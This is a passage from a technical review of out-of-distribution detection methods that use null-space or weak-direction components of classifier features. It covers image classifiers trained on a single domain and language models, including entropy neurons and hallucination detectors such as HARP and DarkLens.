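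CORE does not subtract the mean from the features, so class-specific residuals must come from incomplete collapse. Liu and Qin do subtract it, and their score relies on the direction that CORE removes.

Measurements on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 suggest that the shared mean can be large. Abrahao found that the row space held 72.2% of the squared feature length for ID images and 65.3% for OOD images, leaving 27.8% and 34.7% in the null space. This supports the length claim for an ordinarily trained network, using the exact null space. Without the spread of these fractions, however, we cannot tell how well they would separate individual images.

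After the global mean μ_G was subtracted, about 4% of the squared length of training images' features lay outside the subspace of the training classes, compared with about 9% for near-OOD images. If that subspace nearly coincides with the row space, most of a familiar image's null-space component is the global mean. The gap between the two percentages may be partly due to the use of training images, whose features usually collapse further than those of test images.

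A large shared mean would also help explain why convolutional networks have small alignment gaps. Suppose every residual has a shared part of length 10 and each class adds a perpendicular part of length 3 in its own direction. An OOD image with the same shared part and an addition of length 3 perpendicular to both has a cosine of 100/109 = 0.92 with the class average, a gap of only 0.08. Without the shared part, the cosine would be 0. ResNet features are non-negative, which guarantees a shared mean, whereas transformer features take both signs and can cancel. Yang and colleagues instead interpret the larger gaps in transformers as a sign of stronger class-specific structure.

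Replacing each class's average residual with a single average over all classes would distinguish these explanations. If the AUROC barely fell, the signal would be mostly shared across classes.

### Isolating the null space

To find out what the null space contributes, one could split r into z_other and z_null, average each part within every class, and compute a cosine for each. On ResNet-50, the undivided residual had an AUROC of 84.3%. The null-space cosine will probably retain some of that performance, since Zöngür and colleagues detected far-OOD images well with a cosine score from the exact null-space component.

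The more demanding test is whether z_null improves a detector that already uses the logits properly. The energy score alone is too weak a baseline, since on ViT-B/16 it left a useful signal in the logits. A better baseline would combine the energy score with the cosine of z_other, which is computable from the logits and W. Any further gain from the null-space cosine would support the information claim. Wang and colleagues describe the information that the logits lose as class-agnostic. If they are right, replacing the class averages of z_null with one overall average should barely reduce detection performance, and the class-specific part of CORE's signal should lie mainly in z_other.

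Varying the number of classes would provide another control, because it changes the size of the null space without changing the architecture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that OOD benchmarks have generally overlooked the effect of the number of classes. Yang and colleagues list among their models a ViT-B/16 with a CIFAR-100 output layer, which does have a null space, but it is not one of the five models in their results. A comparison using that model would also change the training data, so it would be cleaner to train the same transformer on nested subsets of ImageNet's classes.

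A single average direction may also describe some classes poorly. In their study of training sets with unequal class sizes, Peng and colleagues measured how far the null-space components of familiar images scatter around their class mean μ_c:

scatter of class c = Σᵢ ‖P_null(zᵢ − μ_c)‖² / (n_c − 1)

Here P_null extracts the null-space component and n_c is the number of images in the class. Rare classes often had more scatter than common ones, and their features were 13% to 49% longer in the networks plotted. Scatter grows with the square of feature length, so a 49% increase in length would more than double the scatter even if the directions varied no more than in a common class. A null-space cosine removes this effect of length, but the average direction is less certain when a class has few images, so the split's results should be reported separately for rare and common classes.

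## Classifiers trained on one kind of image, where the evidence may be missing

Most networks in the experiments were trained on CIFAR or ImageNet, whose classes cover many kinds of picture. Many practical classifiers are trained on a single kind, such as tissue slides or satellite images. These classifiers tend to have few classes and therefore a very large null space. A ResNet-50 that distinguishes five types of kidney tissue has at least 2,043 null directions among its 2,048 feature dimensions. But measuring features along those directions can help detect out-of-distribution inputs only if the network computes something useful along them.

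Yang, Kar and colleagues argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that training a network on one domain (a single source or style of image) leads it to discard whatever distinguishes that domain from others. The same researchers, who are not the group behind CORE, gave the argument a geometric form in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (March 2026). The argument seriously challenges the information claim (that the null-space component helps to identify unfamiliar inputs), because no score can recover what the features no longer contain.

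### Photographs that pass for tissue slides

Both papers fine-tune a ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights. They hold out about a third of each dataset's classes from training and use them as OOD images from the same domain. The OOD images from other domains are digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays. FPR95 here is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, the reverse of the usual definition.

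On slides of colon tissue, the energy score had an FPR95 of 61.0% for unfamiliar tissue types and 70.7% for other domains. Catching 95% of the texture photographs would have meant rejecting 98.5% of the ordinary slides, but for chest X-rays the FPR95 was only 3.1%.

The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the features and not the logits, averaged 12.5% over the same other domains. Most of the evidence that the energy score missed was therefore still present in the features of this network. (The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* gives 53% for handwritten digits, but that is the average of the maximum softmax probability over all the other domains. For digits the figure was 38.2%.)

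### The argument from information

Yang and colleagues divide an image into class features x_y, which determine its label, and domain features x_d, which are independent of the class features. They model training as minimising

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets the trade-off. The best representation z keeps everything about the label y and as little as possible about the rest of the image. Domain features cost information and do not help to predict the label, so the theorem concludes that I(x_d; z) = 0. As an illustration, they suggest that a model might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignore the colour.

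However, the theorem concerns information measured over the training images, which all come from one domain. Suppose z includes a feature that equals 0 on every tissue slide and 100 on every other picture. This feature is constant during training, so it adds no information and the representation remains optimal. It would still detect images from other domains perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that the training objective does not require such a feature, but not that training removes it.

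Their experiments do not measure mutual information directly either. They use Fano's inequality, which relates information to prediction errors. If half the images come from the training domain and half from others, a detector with error rate e implies that z carries at least 1 − H(e) bits about which half an image belongs to, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

An error rate of 5% implies at least 0.71 bits of information, while an error rate of 40% implies at least 0.03 bits, though the amount could still be the full 1 bit. Poor detection therefore doesn't establish that the information is missing, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may use it badly.

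### Two measures of collapse

*Beyond the Class Subspace* calls the geometric version of the problem domain-sensitivity collapse. Its extreme case is neural collapse.

The first diagnostic is the effective rank of the features. Let λ̂ᵢ be the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ λ̂ᵢ log λ̂ᵢ)

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38. The effective-rank ratio is the effective rank divided by the number of classes C. A ratio near 1 means that the features vary along about as many directions as there are classes.

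The second diagnostic is the within-class variance fraction:

variance around the class means / total variance

It would be 0 under complete collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports both diagnostics for eight datasets. The last two columns of the table show FPR95 on images from other domains, in percent.

| Training data | Classes | Training images | Effective-rank ratio | Within-class fraction | Mahalanobis | Energy score |
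|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 46,650 | 0.86 | 0.009 | 12.7 | 70.7 |
| Food | 67 | 50,250 | 0.97 | 0.020 | 52.2 | 62.9 |
| Fashion products | 7 | 31,500 | 0.88 | 0.028 | 6.3 | 15.8 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 14,625 | 1.15 | 0.065 | 13.7 | 50.1 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 108,060 | 1.06 | 0.072 | 3.7 | 79.2 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 2,307 | 1.13 | 0.651 | 30.2 | 34.1 |
| Garbage | 6 | 2,310 | 13.17 | 0.772 | 14.5 | 35.0 |
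| Rocks | 5 | 1,245 | 61.58 | 0.895 | 46.5 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues call the collapse severe for the first six datasets and mild for garbage and rocks. They attribute the difference to variety, since photographs of one type of rock can look very different from each other.

The amount of training is another possible cause. The three datasets with the highest within-class fractions also have by far the fewest images. Every network trained for 300 epochs in batches of 256, or about 1,500 steps for rocks and 127,000 for kidney tissue. Training on a random 1,245 kidney images for 300 epochs would help separate the two explanations.

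The severity of the collapse does not predict how well the detectors work. Kidney tissue has a severe collapse and the best Mahalanobis result, while rocks have the mildest collapse and nearly the worst result. Variety among the familiar rocks could itself make unfamiliar images harder to detect.

The diagnostics also don't measure how far the features shrank. Both are ratios, so they can fall either because variation within classes gets smaller or because the class means move further apart.

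### When distances and logits would both fail

For the theory, *Beyond the Class Subspace* defines the class subspace as the span of the top k principal directions of the ID features, with k close to C − 1. Let P project onto this subspace, and let P⊥ = I − P extract the rest of a feature vector. Distance and logit scores are both in trouble if two conditions hold:

- OOD features closely match ID features inside the class subspace.
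- ID and OOD features both have very little length outside it.

The class subspace comes from the variance of the data, not from W, so a logit score could still register some of what lies outside it. The bound for logit scores takes this into account:

difference between ID and OOD scores ≤ ‖W‖ε + Lητ

The left side is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the ID scores would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match that of the OOD scores. On the right, ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, ε is the mismatch inside the class subspace, and τ is the typical length outside it. The factor η is the most that W stretches any unit vector outside the class subspace. L is at most 1 for the energy score and 2 for the maximum softmax probability.

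The energy score changes by at most the length of the change in the logits. That change is W times the difference between the ID and OOD feature vectors, and the difference has one part inside the class subspace and one outside it. The inside part contributes at most ‖W‖ε, and the outside part at most η times the sum of the lengths of the two vectors' outside parts. The printed bound includes only one of these lengths, so its last term should be up to twice as large. For example, if ‖W‖ = 2, ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and both outside lengths are 0.2, the scores differ by at most 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14.

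If the class subspace contained the whole row space of W, η would be 0. The part outside the class subspace would then lie in the null space, and the bound would reduce to the familiar algebra. One can compute η for any trained network, but the paper does not report its values.

The corresponding bound, which says that ID and OOD nearest-neighbour distances differ by at most ε + 4τ², is wrong. Suppose all ID features equal their class means, and OOD features differ from those means only by a component of length 0.1 outside the class subspace. The nearest-neighbour distances are then 0 and 0.1, but with ε = 0 and τ = 0.1 the bound allows a difference of only 0.04. The proof in the appendix derives a term proportional to τ, then replaces it with τ².

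Detection depends on how large the difference between scores is compared with the spread of the ID scores, so a small difference does not imply poor detection, even with correct constants. For example, dividing every feature vector by 1,000 also divides the nearest-neighbour distances and the bound by 1,000, but the order of the distances stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

The Mahalanobis distance makes this comparison by dividing by the variance in each direction. Implementations usually add a small constant λ to every variance to keep the division stable. The part outside the class subspace then contributes at most its squared length divided by λ. If the squared length is 0.0001, the contribution is at most 0.01 when λ = 0.01, but it could reach 100 when λ = 0.000001. So whether the Mahalanobis distance fails depends on both λ and the collapse.

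The kidney-tissue network fits this objection, because the evidence was apparently faint but still present. The network's collapse was severe, and the energy score's FPR95 was 79.2%, but the Mahalanobis distance's was 3.7%. Nearest-neighbour distances, which do not adjust for variance, had an FPR95 of 31.5%.

### Longer on average, but by how much?

The account also predicts that OOD features have a larger component outside the class subspace than ID features, even if both components are small. This is close to the length claim, that unfamiliar inputs have larger null-space fractions, but the prediction concerns the component's length, ‖P⊥z‖, rather than a fraction, and the subspace is derived from variance.

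*Beyond the Class Subspace* compares the average lengths in five splits of each dataset, with different classes held out in each split. The OOD average was higher in all 10 splits of the garbage and rocks datasets, and in 28 of the 30 splits of the other six. The splits of a dataset share many images, so the 40 comparisons are not independent, but the direction of the difference is consistent.

The main text refers to the supplement for the split-level statistics, but the supplement gives no lengths or gaps. It is also unclear whether the OOD images came from other domains, held-out classes or both.

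The counts are weak evidence about detection without the size of the gaps. Suppose the lengths for ID and OOD images are normally distributed, with averages of 1.00 and 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group. With 10,000 images per group, the gap is about 14 times its standard error, so the OOD average would be higher in practically every split. But the AUROC would be only 56%, and catching 95% of the OOD images would mean rejecting 93% of the ID images.

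A few extreme images could also account for a higher average. Suppose every ID image has a length of 1, while 95% of OOD images have a length of 0.9 and the other 5% have a length of 5. The OOD average is then 1.105, but most OOD images are shorter than every ID image, so the AUROC of the length is 5%.

The global mean, which also affects NuSA, may hide differences too. If the mean has a large component outside the class subspace, even a distinctive change in the rest of P⊥z may barely affect the length of P⊥z.

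### Training with a teacher

The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, gives the network a reason to keep information that the class labels do not require. The teacher is DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from varied images without class labels. It stays fixed while the classifier, or student, trains:

1. The method computes the teacher's mean features for each class and subtracts the overall mean.
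2. It removes the directions spanned by these centred means from the teacher's features of each training image. The remainder reflects differences within classes, such as style and image acquisition.
3. A small extra network tries to predict the direction of this remainder from the student's features z. The loss adds one minus the cosine between prediction and target to the usual cross-entropy.

The method needs the teacher and the extra network only during training. It uses no OOD images, so it relies on differences within one domain to make the features sensitive to other domains.

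The table shows the average FPR95 over the eight datasets for a ResNet-50, in percent.

| Score | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, with teacher | Held-out classes, ordinary training | Held-out classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 13.94 | 70.12 | 59.07 |
| ViM | 26.43 | 15.65 | 70.12 | 60.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.98 | 22.71 | 70.28 | 68.39 |
| Energy score | 52.69 | 41.73 | 73.92 | 67.48 |

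On other domains, the Mahalanobis distance improved by 11.61 points and ViM by 10.78. The abstract lists a 12.87-point improvement for nearest neighbours, but the table's figures give 12.27. The Mahalanobis gain is less certain, because the supplement's results for the individual datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after, a gain of 6.9 points.

A Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2 features alone had an FPR95 of 1.09% on other domains but 81.21% on held-out classes. For colon tissue, the FPR95 on held-out classes was 100% and the AUROC was 29%, so the distance usually scored unfamiliar tissue types as more ID-like than familiar ones. Recognising a new domain evidently requires different features from recognising a new class within a domain.

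The results do not establish that the remedy works by reversing the collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* states that larger gains in effective rank go with proportionally larger reductions in FPR95, and illustrates this with five of the eight datasets. Two of the other three do not fit this pattern well. For yoga poses, the effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but the Mahalanobis FPR95 also rose slightly, from 30.2% to 31.7%. For garbage, the average effective rank fell from 79.0 to 64.9, and the FPR95 rose from 14.5% to 17.9%. The energy score's FPR95 also rose on fashion products, from 15.8% to 53.7%.

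Yang and colleagues had earlier proposed leaving the classifier unchanged and placing a domain filter before it. The filter measures the distance from an image to its nearest training images in DINOv2's feature space, and rejects the image if that distance exceeds the distance for 99% of the training images. The remaining images go to an ordinary detector. When that detector used nearest neighbours, adding the filter lowered the ResNet-50's average FPR95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%, and barely changed it for held-out classes.

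That average excludes rocks, where the filter lowered the FPR95 only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The filter's threshold was very lenient because the rock photographs vary so much, and they include what looks like a marble countertop. Setting the threshold at 98% lowered the FPR95 to 27.9%, but the filter then rejected more of the familiar images.

*Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a training loss that pushes the features of auxiliary OOD images into directions perpendicular to the main ID directions. A network trained this way could satisfy the length claim because of this loss, so its success would not show that ordinary training has the same effect.

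### Suppressed or untouched?

Zöngür and colleagues argue that the loss does not depend on the unused directions, so the network behaves along them much as it did before training. Yang and colleagues agree that the loss does not support these directions but conclude that training suppresses them.

A linear model shows how both can be right. Let the features be z = Ax, and suppose the second pixel is 0 in every training image. For each image, every row of the gradient of the loss with respect to A is a multiple of xᵀ, so the second column of A, which determines the response to that pixel, gets zero gradient. Without weight decay, the column keeps its starting values, and an OOD image with a bright second pixel produces unusual features. With weight decay, the column shrinks towards zero, and the pixel eventually has almost no effect on the features.

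The outcome then depends on how long training lasts. In these experiments, the learning rate starts at 0.1, the weight decay is 0.0005, and a momentum of 0.9 makes the effect of weight decay about ten times as strong. If the learning rate follows a cosine curve to zero, as in *Domain Feature Collapse*, weight decay alone would shrink an unused weight to almost nothing when training on kidney tissue, but only to about 69% of its starting value when training on rocks. Normalisation layers in a real network complicate this estimate because they can compensate for smaller weights, but it still agrees with the severe collapse on kidney tissue and the mild one on rocks.

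Fine-tuning experiments on DINOv2 provide better evidence against the idea that training leaves unused directions unchanged. The original network had a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 1.09% on other domains. After ordinary fine-tuning on the eight datasets, the average was 22.30%, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that the effective rank fell during training. If the unused directions had kept their original behaviour, they would have preserved much of DINOv2's ability to recognise other domains.

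Teacher-guided training did little to prevent this loss of domain information, lowering the FPR95 only to 21.46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher added little because the student started from the same weights. The training objective may also be too easy to satisfy, because it measures only the direction of a prediction and the extra network can amplify a faint signal. The student can therefore meet the target even if the domain information has only a small magnitude in z.

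The strongest results for unused directions come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the exact null-space component had a far-OOD AUROC of 92.20%. ImageNet's classes come from many visual domains, so features that distinguish domains also help to distinguish classes, and training encourages the earlier layers to compute them. For this reason, Yang and colleagues limit their argument to single-domain training. Peng and colleagues nevertheless report that detectors that do well on complex OOD images can miss digits, textures and sensor noise, and they also attribute this to the compression of features into the directions of the class means.

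Neither side has compared the same null directions before and after training. One could fine-tune DINOv2 on tissue slides, take the null space of W after training, and project the original and fine-tuned features of the same images onto it. If the original projections separated photographs from slides and the fine-tuned ones did not, training would have removed evidence from the null space. If both separated them equally well, the loss of detection would come from how the scores weight the null-space component against the rest of the features.

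## Language models, where normalisation comes before the output weights

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. At each position in a text, it predicts the next token. Its final layer, called the unembedding matrix, turns the hidden state at that position into one logit per token. GPT-2 Small has 768 features and 50,257 tokens, and LLaMA 2 7B has 4,096 features and 32,000 tokens. Because the matrix has a row for each token and a column for each feature, it has far more rows than columns and normally has no exact null space, as with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) note in *HARP* that singular values of exactly zero rarely occur in practice.

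Language models have directions with very small singular values. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values for GPT-2 Small drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. They call the space of these last directions an effective null space. The cutoff is partly a matter of choice. Stolfo and colleagues use 12 directions for GPT-2 Small, while Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) count 40 in *Context Copying Modulation*. For LLaMA 2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues use 40 of the 4,096 directions, but Cancedda (2024) takes the weakest 5%, about 205, in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*.

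Preprocessing the unembedding matrix can also change which directions count as weak. Tighidet and colleagues first subtract the matrix's average row from every row. The direction that raises all logits equally, and so leaves the softmax output unchanged, then has a singular value of zero.

### How normalisation flattens the logits

ResNet-50 passes its features straight to the final layer. LLaMA 2 first applies RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state h by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each feature by a learned scale. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds learned constants. If W absorbs the learned scales, RMSNorm gives

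z = √d · h / ‖h‖

so z always has length √d. Suppose for a moment that W has an exact null space, and split h into h_row and h_null. The logits are then

Wz = √d · (‖h_row‖ / ‖h‖) · W(h_row / ‖h_row‖)

The factor in brackets is the NuSA score of h. It multiplies every logit, so a longer null-space part shrinks all the logits by the same factor. This makes the prediction less confident but does not change the order of the tokens.

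Weak directions have nearly the same effect as null directions. Suppose a model has three features and four tokens, and its output weight matrix has the rows (3, 0, 0.01), (−3, 0, 0.01), (0, 3, −0.01) and (0, −3, −0.01). The singular values are 4.24, 4.24 and 0.02, so there is no null space, but the third feature barely affects the logits directly. Suppose also that the hidden state is (2, 1, 0) and the last component before the normalisation adds (0, 0, 4). The table shows the result, and what would happen if the divisor kept its old value.

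| Hidden state | Divisor | Two highest logits | Top probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1.29 | 4.65, 2.32 | 91.0% | 4.74 |
| (2, 1, 4) | 2.65 | 2.28, 1.12 | 73.8% | 2.59 |
| (2, 1, 4) | 1.29 (old value) | 4.68, 2.29 | 91.5% | 4.77 |

Almost all of the effect comes from the normalisation's divisor. A component in a weak or null direction can therefore change a score computed from the logits, provided it is added before the normalisation.

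The exact invariance still holds for z, the vector that W multiplies. But z has a fixed length, so its null-space part can grow only if its row-space part shrinks. In a network with a true null space and this normalisation, the logits determine z_row, which leaves a squared length of d − ‖z_row‖² for z_null. They therefore determine the null-space fraction, but not the direction of z_null. ViT-B/16 also normalises before its output layer, so this applies to a version of it with ten classes.

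In a language model, as in the ImageNet ViT-B/16, all of z can in principle be recovered from the logits, but small singular values make the recovery sensitive to errors in the logits. With a singular value of 0.02, an error of 0.001 can become an error of 0.05 in z.

### Neurons that act through the divisor

Trained models use this mechanism. A neuron in a model's last block adds a multiple of a fixed vector, its output weights, to the hidden state. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalises large weights, so they reasoned that such neurons must be useful. Earlier work had named them entropy neurons, because they change the entropy (the spread) of the predicted probabilities.

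The main experiment by Stolfo and colleagues resembles the last two rows of the table. They fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated the measurement with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the six, the effect with the divisor fixed was only a small fraction of the total effect. The output weights of all six lay almost entirely in the effective null space. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B.

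A large weak component does not necessarily mean that the input is unfamiliar. When GPT-2 Small reads the same 100 tokens twice in a row, it predicts the second copy with high confidence. One entropy neuron reduces this confidence, and preventing its activation from rising above its earlier average lowered the output entropy by up to 70%. The neuron was adding length in weak directions on unusually predictable text. On ordinary web text, it slightly increased the loss when the model was right and limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong.

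Later work confirmed the mechanism but gave it a smaller role. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced every LayerNorm divisor in GPT-2 with a constant and fine-tuned the models to compensate. Fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their averages then no longer changed GPT-2 Medium's loss, which is almost exactly what the algebra predicts for a constant divisor. The model also became overconfident, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53, but Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons' effect is only one of the causes.

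Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, found that confidence also changes earlier in the network. They applied the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of each layer of Phi-2 while it answered multiple-choice humanities questions. Accuracy levelled off at about layer 26, but the mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew until layer 28, then shrank by layer 31. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) extends this layer-by-layer approach to fake news detection.

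Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons also suppress copying from the prompt. They gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer came from the prompt, from the model's memory or from neither. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average values changed the source in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had come from neither source changed to the one given in the prompt, compared with 0.2% when they fixed random neurons. Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons did not have unusually large weights, so the original way of finding them does not work for every model.

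### Weak directions in ordinary text

Cancedda, also in 2024, studied the weak end of the spectrum in LLaMA 2 and named it the dark subspace. He found that the model uses it to support "attention sinks", though he had first thought that a model might store long-range information there, where it would not disturb the next prediction. The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to a constant, so a head whose output isn't needed still has to attend to something, usually the first token, which then serves as the sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer adds a very long vector, almost entirely in dark directions, to the hidden state of that token.

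To check this, Cancedda swapped parts of the hidden states between different texts, at matching positions. Every text begins with the same special token, so the swap left the sink intact, and including the dark directions in the swap no longer made a distinctive difference to the loss. When he removed the dark part from the first token alone, the loss rose sharply. When he kept the dark directions but suppressed a quarter of all directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

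The first token of every familiar text thus has a large weak component in the middle of the network. A detector that treated a large weak share as a sign of unfamiliarity at every layer and position would wrongly flag these texts. This does not contradict the claim about the length of final feature vectors, because the last few layers erase the long vector.

### HARP

HARP uses the weak directions to detect hallucinations, which Hu and colleagues define as answers that are inconsistent with the facts. It splits the hidden state using a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix. Hu and colleagues call the strong part semantic and the weak part reasoning, but these names are an interpretation, since the decomposition only sorts directions by their effect on the logits.

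The detector works in three steps:

1. For each token of an answer, it takes the coordinates of the hidden state along the weakest directions. Performance was best with 256 of them, which is 7% of the features in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 6% in LLaMA-3.1-8B.
2. A small neural network, trained on answers labelled as right or wrong, turns these coordinates into a score between 0 and 1.
3. The highest score of any token becomes the score of the whole answer.

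On the TriviaQA question set, HARP had an AUROC of 92.8% with Qwen and 92.9% with LLaMA, compared with 85.3% and 76.3% for the best alternatives. The next table gives AUROCs, in percent, for two other question sets, on which Hu and colleagues also ran controls.

| Method | Qwen, NQ Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, NQ Open | LLaMA, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 84.0 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
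| Same classifier, random choice of directions | 67.6 | 68.6 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| Same classifier, equal number of features, no projection | 62.9 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 73.5 |
| Best alternative method | 78.9 | 64.4 | 62.7 | 71.4 |

The comparison with the alternatives is biased towards HARP, because HARP learns from labelled answers and measures such as perplexity (how improbable an answer is under the model that produced it) do not. The two controls are fairer, and they show that the weak directions were much more useful than an equal number of others. But both controls are weak baselines with Qwen on NQ Open, where they did worse than perplexity, which reached 76.5% without any training. A classifier using all 3,584 or 4,096 features would show whether the weak directions contain information that the rest of the hidden state lacks.

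The test set may also make the task easier. Hu and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and called the question known if at least one was right. They trained on 75% of the known questions and tested on the remaining known questions and all the unknown ones. Nearly every answer to an unknown question is wrong, so a detector can do well by recognising hard questions without judging the answers. The signal does carry over between question sets, however, since a detector trained on TriviaQA was almost as accurate on NQ Open as one trained on NQ Open itself.

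HARP's equations multiply the hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix, without the normalisation. To justify the split, Hu and colleagues removed the weak part when computing the logits and found that the chosen tokens kept their top ranks. That test cannot rule out an effect on confidence, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor preserves their order. If the hidden states come from before the normalisation, some of the signal may already affect the output by making the prediction flatter.

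HARP supports a loose form of the information claim, one about weak directions rather than null ones and wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. It does not test the length claim, because its classifier can use any pattern in the coordinates.

### A ratio that works in the opposite direction

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, do measure length. Their dark matter ratio is

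‖h_dark‖ / ‖h‖

where h_dark is the part of the hidden state in the weakest directions. They use it to detect a different kind of hallucination, a statement that the supplied text does not support. A high ratio indicates that the model is relying on the text, so the risk is greater when the ratio is low. A detector built on the length claim would treat a high ratio as the warning sign.

To support this reading, they gave Qwen3-8B passages containing a false fact and shuffled the dark components among positions in layers 20 to 23, leaving the first token alone. The model then preferred the passage's answer in 22% of cases, down from 88%. A control shuffle of directions from the middle of the spectrum, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, lowered the share only to 81%. On sports questions without a passage, the dark shuffle lowered accuracy from 95% to 93%, and the control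 lowered it to 81%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dark shuffle had a smaller effect on how often the model preferred the passage's answer, lowering the share from 83% to 65%. The dark directions therefore do more than maintain attention sinks, contrary to Cancedda's conclusion.

The ratio had an AUROC of 72% as a detector on answers by Llama-2-7B. Replacing the dark directions with middle ones lowered this to 50%, and replacing them with random ones lowered it to 52%. Kuleshova and colleagues combine the ratio with a measure of how strongly the model draws on its memory to make a detector called DarkLens, which had AUROCs between 58% and 77% across three datasets and six models. DarkLens needs no trained classifier, but they used validation data to choose its layer and the number of directions.

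The ratio works best at about 80% of the network's depth and gets worse near the final layer. At about 80% depth, a direction that the unembedding matrix barely uses can still affect the prediction, because later layers respond to it. The shuffling experiment depends on this effect, so its result is about how a model passes information between layers and provides little evidence about what the final layer discards.

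### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, argue that the two tasks are related, since an image classifier that must name an unknown object is in effect hallucinating. They adapt two scores from image research, one based on Liu and Qin's alignment score and the other on how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. Neither score isolates the weak directions. On commonsense questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores had AUROCs of 66.1% and up to 69.2%, against 63.2% for perplexity.

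Such transfers succeed even though the tasks differ. A model can answer an ordinary question wrongly, and it can correctly summarise a kind of document it has never seen. *AP-OOD* (2026), which addresses unfamiliar inputs directly, gives the example of a news-summarisation model that receives a cooking recipe. The recipe is unfamiliar whether or not the model summarises it accurately. AP-OOD detects such inputs from information about individual tokens.

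That example could also be used to test the weak directions directly, by giving the model news articles and recipes and comparing the share of each hidden state that lies in those directions just before the final normalisation. The test would have to exclude the first token and match the texts for repetition, since the first token and repetition can both raise this share even in familiar text. It would also need a baseline computed from the logits, because some of the same information reaches them through the normalisation.
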